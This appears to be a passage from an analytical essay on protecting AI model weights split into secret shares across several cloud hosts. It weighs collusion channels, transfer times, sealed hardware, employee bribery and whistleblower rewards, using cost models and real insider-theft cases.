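A token cannot stop a poker player from broadcasting that it has the ace of spades. The security proof therefore assumes that nobody breaks the protocol in this way. Everyone can see who broadcast the message, so Ciampi and colleagues add a financial penalty that makes sending it unprofitable. If the parties were hosts, one forbidden message could contain an entire share, encrypted so that only the accomplice could read it, and the penalty would have to outweigh a gain of $3 billion.

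The simple version also makes little sense for weights. If the hosts entered their shares as inputs, the leader's token would hold the complete model, and the developer would again depend on one chip in one company's building. A second version would keep the shares apart, because each token computes only its owner's part of an ordinary secure computation. But a host that enters its own share into a token must already have that share outside the token.

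### The hosts' other channels

All these designs need something to keep the parties apart while the protocol runs. That is feasible for an evening of poker, but cloud companies hold their shares for months, and they have phones, private networks, staff who meet at conferences, and often contracts with one another. Any such route that the protocol doesn't control is an out-of-band channel. Passive pooling requires only such a channel, so even a perfectly collusion-free protocol would not prevent it.

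Hosts would not want to send whole shares through hidden signals in the protocol, because at six bits per message, a share of 8 terabytes would take more than 10 trillion messages. Hidden signals are much better suited to short secrets, such as an invitation to collude or a password. Blocking these signals helps only if the hosts have no easier way to send those secrets, such as a phone call.

### How long it takes to send a share

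A developer might hope that shares are too large to move unnoticed. For a model with a trillion weights, each stored as an 8-byte number modulo 2^64, a share is 8 terabytes. With replicated sharing, each host stores two such shares, but its accomplice lacks only one of them, so the host still has to send only 8 terabytes.

Colluders might not need every digit of each weight, since developers often run models with one byte per weight or less. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the hosts send one byte per weight.

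| Speed of the channel | 8 terabytes | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 1.8 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 18 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 7.4 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 2 years | 3 months |
| 100 kilobits a second | 20 years | 2.5 years |

Cloud companies transfer data fast enough that size is no barrier. Eight terabytes also fit on a single hard drive, which an employee could carry out of the building.

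A slow enough channel would protect the model, because the copy loses value while the hosts wait for it. In the running example, the copy is worth $6 billion to the pair and loses about a fifth of its value with each month of delay. At p = 5%, the two hosts expect to lose $2.9 billion between them, so a delay of a little over three months makes the theft unprofitable. To cause that delay, the developer would have to limit the channel to about 8 megabits a second for the full share, or 1 megabit a second for the smaller one. A state that wanted the model for cyberattacks might still find it useful much later. If the copy lost only a tenth of its value each month, it would start out worth $11.5 billion to the pair. Its value would take about a year to fall to $2.9 billion, so the limit for the smaller share would be about 250 kilobits a second.

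Hosts that compute on shares need fast links to each other, so limiting their total traffic would slow the service as well as any theft. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second of legitimate messages could transfer a share of the weights in two hours. Somebody would therefore have to check what the messages contain.

### Why shares shouldn't come from a short seed

The size of a share offers no protection if the host can recreate it from something small. Cryptographers often save storage by generating a long list of random-looking numbers from a short random number, called a seed. In 2-of-2 sharing, the developer could give the first host a 32-byte seed instead of a terabyte-sized list, and the host could generate its share when needed. The second host's share would still have to be full size, because it depends on the weights.

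To collude, the first host would then only have to send the seed, which would take about 3 milliseconds even at 100 kilobits a second. An employee could also read it out over the phone as 64 letters and digits, or hide it in 43 messages that carry six bits each. The second host would have the whole model, but the first would still need a large transfer or a payment to get anything in return.

Replicated sharing has the same weakness. The developer split the number 17 into the pieces 25, 40 and 52, picking the first two at random and calculating the third. If the random pieces come from seeds, host A holds both seeds, and hosts B and C each hold one seed and the full-size piece. In every pair of hosts, one can complete the other's set of pieces by sending a single seed.

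A developer that relies on slow channels should therefore give the hosts full-size shares. It can still generate them from a seed on its own machines, as long as no host ever sees the seed. Each piece takes 8 terabytes of storage, which costs little compared with the computers that run a frontier model.

### Isolated hardware with one monitored link

These protocols would be more useful if a host's share sat inside a sealed machine that the host powered and cooled but couldn't open. The developer would load the share directly, so the host never had another copy. The machine's only network connection would run through a monitor.

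The monitor would need to belong to the developer or to someone outside the group of hosts. It could release messages at fixed times, which would remove signals based on timing. To check the contents, the developer could supply all the random numbers in advance, so that each message had only one correct value, as in the second phase of Lepinski and colleagues' protocol. The developer could then avoid the computationally demanding proofs by sending its own test prompts and recomputing the messages they should produce. The machines see only shares of a prompt, so they couldn't tell a test prompt from a real user's. If one prompt in 100 were a test, a machine that altered its messages for 500 prompts would have less than a 1% chance of going undetected.

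Monitoring a machine's link closes hidden channels only if the machine's seal reveals tampering. A host has months of private access to the machine, and if it can open it without leaving a trace, it can copy its share of the weights to a drive and bypass the monitored link. Repairs are a particular problem, since staff need to replace failed parts without getting access to the data. The developer also has to trust whoever built the machine and wrote its software.

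The arrangement resembles the trusted hardware that developers already use, but a host that broke into its machine would get only one share of the model. Two hosts would have to break in to get the whole model, so inspectors would have two seals to check. Suppose that p is otherwise 5%, and that finding one broken seal would expose both hosts. In the running example, inspectors would need only about a 2.9% chance of noticing each broken seal to raise p to the 10.3% that deters the pair.

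## Employees who gain when their company loses

The analysis so far has treated each host as a single decision-maker with $29 billion to lose. But engineers, technicians and contractors work on the machines that store a share, and a buyer could bribe one of them instead of the company. The employee would get the money, and the company would bear nearly all the loss. If this happened at two of the three hosts, the buyer could rebuild the model without either company's agreement.

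RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights lists bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates alongside hacking as ordinary routes of attack. It recommends that developers give fewer people access and watch for disloyal staff. The report covers complete models rather than shares.

### The company's condition and the employee's

A host stays honest if p(L + V) is at least G. For an employee, let B be the bribe, e the chance of being caught, and C what the employee would then lose, including future pay, fines and time in prison. The employee keeps the bribe only if nobody finds out. The employee's figures below, like the host's, are illustrative.

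| | Host | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | G = $3 billion | B = $10 million |
| Loss after exposure | L + V = $29 billion | C = $5 million |
| Stays honest if | p(L + V) ≥ G | eC ≥ (1 − e)B |
| At a 15% chance of exposure | $4.35 billion is more than $3 billion, so the host stays honest | $0.75 million is less than $8.5 million, so the employee takes the bribe |

At 15%, this employee would refuse only bribes below about $0.9 million. A larger L would hardly change that, because even an employee with $2 million of shares in a $1 trillion host would lose only about $40,000 if the theft cost the company $20 billion.

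At p = 5%, two hosts would want at least $2.9 billion for their shares, but two employees might accept $20 million.

Many people would refuse any bribe. *Money and Politics*, a set of Syracuse University course slides, has a version of the model that subtracts a "dishonesty cost" for how bad someone feels about taking a bribe and getting away with it. For most employees, that feeling may outweigh anything a buyer would offer, but a thief needs only one willing employee at each of two hosts.

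### The pay that would deter a bribe

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying people in positions of trust more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would cost them more than dishonesty could bring. Aidt, in *Economic Analysis of Corruption*, works out how much more. Let w be an employee's pay and w₀ the pay in another job, and leave out prison and fines. An honest employee earns w. One who takes the bribe has w + B if nobody notices and w₀ if somebody does, so honesty pays if

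w ≥ (1 − e)(w + B) + e · w₀

Moving the w terms to one side and dividing by e gives the premium over other jobs:

w − w₀ ≥ B · (1 − e) / e

To deter a $10 million bribe with a 10% chance of detection, the premium has to be worth $90 million. An employer could spread this over a long career. At the yearly discount factor of 0.9, an endless premium that starts next year is worth nine times its yearly amount, so $10 million a year would be enough. The host would have to pay it to everyone with access, since it doesn't know who would accept a bribe. The last column assumes that 200 people have access.

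| Bribe | Chance of detection | Value of the premium | Premium per year | Yearly cost to the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $9 million | $1 million | $200 million |
| $1 million | 50% | $1 million | $0.11 million | $22 million |
| $10 million | 10% | $90 million | $10 million | $2 billion |
| $10 million | 50% | $10 million | $1.1 million | $222 million |
| $10 million | 90% | $1.1 million | $0.12 million | $25 million |

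In the third row, the premiums would cost twice what the host earns from the contract. Better detection is a far cheaper way to deter the same bribe.

Evidence from Buenos Aires hospitals, presented by Syracuse University, fits this pattern. When a new administration began checking what purchasing officers paid for basic supplies, prices fell by 14.6%. Officers' pay made no difference to corruption before the checks began or while they were intense, but better-paid officers were less corrupt after the checks became less strict. High pay doesn't deter corruption when nobody is checking, because employees have nothing to fear, and it makes no difference when they are certain to lose any bribe they take, because the bribe is then worthless to them whatever they earn.

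A recent case suggests that high pay doesn't always deter employees from misusing company data. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google security engineer with using confidential search data to win more than $1.2 million on the betting site Polymarket. Mint's *Google techie bet $2.7 million on Polymarket with company secrets* reports that people in comparable jobs can earn up to about $1.24 million a year, mostly in shares. If the charges are true, he risked his career for about one year's pay at that level. According to AP's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026), Google said he had found the data with a tool open to all employees.

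Becker and Stigler also proposed a cheaper scheme. A new employee deposits a sum equal to the required premium, receives the interest as extra pay, and gets the deposit back as a pension. An employee caught taking a bribe loses the deposit. This scheme could cost the employer nothing, but Aidt notes that recruits may be unable to raise the money.

Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, doubt that lack of cash is the main obstacle to deposits, because most employers don't ask for even a small one. They think it more likely that the law restricts such penalties and that harsh ones damage morale. They also point out that an employer could threaten to take the deposit unless the employee worked harder, and that the threat would work even if the money went to charity. Company shares that employees receive only after several years have some of the same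 effect as a deposit, and technology companies already use them widely.

### What insiders gained and lost

In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. According to the indictment, a Chinese start-up had offered him a job at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares.

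A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government. In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The sentence was severe compared with the usual zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

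Trade-secret theft carries a maximum sentence of 10 years, but an employee who looked up actual sentences would expect a much smaller C than that maximum suggests. A well-paid engineer might lose more from years of worse jobs than from a sentence like Ding's.

The bribes in the Coinbase case were tiny compared with the damage. Criminals bribed support agents at outside contractors to copy customer data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and used it to trick customers out of their money. Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, describes a lawsuit alleging that agents in India received $200 for each picture of a customer's account and that one of them photographed as many as 200 accounts a day. She would have earned $40,000 on her busiest days. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, put the agents' normal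 pay at $500–700 a month, so $40,000 would have been about five to seven years' wages.

Coinbase (2026) reports paying $311.2 million in 2025 for reimbursements and legal costs. This averages about $4,500 for each of the just over 69,000 affected customers, more than 20 times the alleged price of a picture.

The agents' employer, TaskUs, dismissed 226 people. It denies the lawsuit's claims, including that supervisors took part, and says it found only two thieves. A judge narrowed the claims against TaskUs in July 2026 (Perera, 2026, *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit*). Coinbase's chief executive said in December 2025 that police in India had arrested a former agent (Bloomberg, 2025, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*). A developer that counts only a host's own staff could miss people like these, who worked for a contractor and earned much less than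 the client's engineers.

Some insiders get caught quickly. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI had found the device about two days after it was installed. Security footage showed the engineer near the room nearly a dozen times the month before, according to the complaint described in AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken model weights. He faces up to five years in prison, according to Reuters' *OpenAI employee arrested for planting hidden recording device in office*.

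Copying a share might attract less attention than planting a hidden microphone, which has no innocent explanation, because a host's staff make backups and replace drives as part of their work.

### The odds at three hosts

Suppose 200 people at each host can reach its share, and each of them has a 0.1% chance of being corruptible, meaning willing to copy it for a price a buyer would pay. The chance that a host has at least one such person is

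1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

If the hosts are independent, two particular hosts both have one with a probability of 3.3%. With x for the chance at one host, the probability that at least two of the three have a corruptible employee is

3x²(1 − x) + x³ = 8.7%

Nobody knows the true rate, but the calculation shows which precautions help most. A two-person rule requires two people to approve and carry out any access to the share, so one corruptible employee cannot reach it alone.

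| Arrangement | Chance that a given host's staff could sell its share | Chance that enough hosts' staff could |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 sharing, 200 people per host | 18% | 8.7% |
| 3-of-5 sharing, 200 people per host | 18% | 4.5% |
| 3-of-3 sharing, 200 people per host | 18% | 0.6% |
| 2-of-3 sharing, 20 people per host | 2.0% | 0.12% |
| 2-of-3 sharing, 200 people per host, two-person rule | 1.7% | 0.09% |

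Cutting access from 200 people to 20 reduces the risk about 75-fold, and a two-person rule reduces it slightly more. Both measures can cost less than adding hosts.

The two-person rule helps less if one corrupt employee can recruit another. The plaintiffs in the Coinbase lawsuit allege that an agent and an accomplice recruited colleagues. If a lone corruptible employee had a 20% chance of persuading a colleague, the chance that one host's staff could sell would rise to 5%, and the chance that two hosts' staff could sell would rise from 0.09% to 0.7%. A host could make recruitment harder by choosing the second person from a different team, or at random just before the work begins.

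Staff at different hosts may not be independent either. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers (two sisters and the husband of one of them) on charges of stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies. Prosecutors say Google files ended up on work devices at two other companies where family members worked, according to San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*. Staff with no ties to each other can also be connected by a buyer who approaches several companies. TaskUs said the criminals who recruited its agents had targeted other contractors too.

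If the three hosts were so alike that they always had a corruptible employee at the same time, the 8.7% would rise to 18%. A contractor that serviced all three hosts would link them more directly, since one of its technicians might be able to copy two shares alone.

These odds overstate the danger in one respect, because a buyer still has to find the corruptible employee. If each honest employee had a 1% chance of reporting an approach, a buyer who had to ask 100 of them at one host would have a 37% chance of not being reported. Doing the same at a second host would reduce that to 13%. The buyer doesn't face this risk if the insider makes the first approach. Ding was discussing business with Chinese companies while he still worked at Google.

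A developer can give hosts a reason to take these precautions by making each host pay if its share is lost, no matter who took it. The host is better placed than the developer to decide who gets access.

### When the company is the thief

Employees' separate interests protect the model when their company decides to collude. Managers can't pool shares alone. They need employees to copy the data, arrange the transfer, and run or sell the reassembled model, and any of those employees could tell the developer or the police.

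Let m be the number of people at both hosts who know about the theft, and r the chance that any one of them reveals it. If they act independently and the theft has a 5% chance of coming to light in other ways, the exposure probability is

p = 1 − 0.95 · (1 − r)ᵐ

| People who know | r = 0.2% | r = 1% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.8% | 8.7% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 14.1% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 8.7% | 22.3% | 65.9% |
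| 50 | 14.0% | 42.5% | 92.7% |

Six people with a 1% chance each, or 29 with a 0.2% chance each, would be enough to reach the 10.3% that deters the pair.

These figures count only people who understand what is happening. An engineer might copy a share to a new site, believing it was a backup, and never learn that another host had sent its share there too. A sale to an outside buyer might therefore involve very few people who know what is going on. Using the copy to improve the host's own products would involve many more people, and some of them would probably wonder where the model came from.

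The value of r is also uncertain. Managers would choose people they trusted, which lowers r, and a person who knew that 20 others shared the secret might wait for one of them to speak. But people also leave, fall out with their managers or come under investigation for something else. One dismissal could give several of them a reason to talk at the same time.

### Rewards for employees

An employee who reports their company risks their career for little in return. In an earlier study of fraud at large US companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that 82% of employees who had revealed a fraud under their own names said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. One likely reason is that health-care fraud often cheats the government, and people who report fraud against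 the government can claim part of the money recovered.

Two well-known US programmes reward whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money recovered. The stock-market regulator pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Neither programme covers theft from a private AI developer as such, but an employee might qualify if a listed host had misled its shareholders about the theft. Trade-secret law offers no reward, but it protects an employee who discloses a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

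Even a programme that covered trade secrets might pay modestly. An award of 10–30% of the $60 million fine in the UMC case would have been $6–18 million. An employee with $9 million of future pay at risk and a 50% chance of an award would need that award to be at least $18 million to break even.

The developer could offer the money itself. Coinbase refused to pay its blackmailers $20 million and instead offered the same sum for information leading to arrests and convictions. An employee may need a far smaller reward than the $1.55 billion needed to persuade a colluding host at p = 5%, for the same reason that an employee is cheaper to bribe than a host.

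A reward also makes silence more expensive for the hosts, because the developer pays only the first person to report, while the hosts have to keep everyone who knows quiet. At p = 5%, the pair expects a net gain of $3.1 billion. If 20 people knew, matching a reward of $155 million for each of them would use up the entire gain. If only four people knew, the reward would have to be about $775 million to have the same effect. In either case, it would have to be larger to make up for any career the employee lost.

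The hosts might use threats instead of money. Employees may also be unsure whether reporting is safe. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. The researchers argued in a public letter that such abrupt firings could discourage others from raising safety concerns, according to Reuters.

Collusion is also hard to prove. The people who copied host A's share may know nothing about host B, and the executives who know about both stand to gain the most from silence. Employees, like hosts, could stage a theft to collect the reward, so the developer could ask for evidence that managers had ordered it, such as messages or payment records.

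The developer could make the offer credible by writing it into the hosting contract. The contract would require the host to tell everyone with access about the reward, let them contact the developer directly, and promise not to punish them for doing so. A host that refused these terms would have to explain why.
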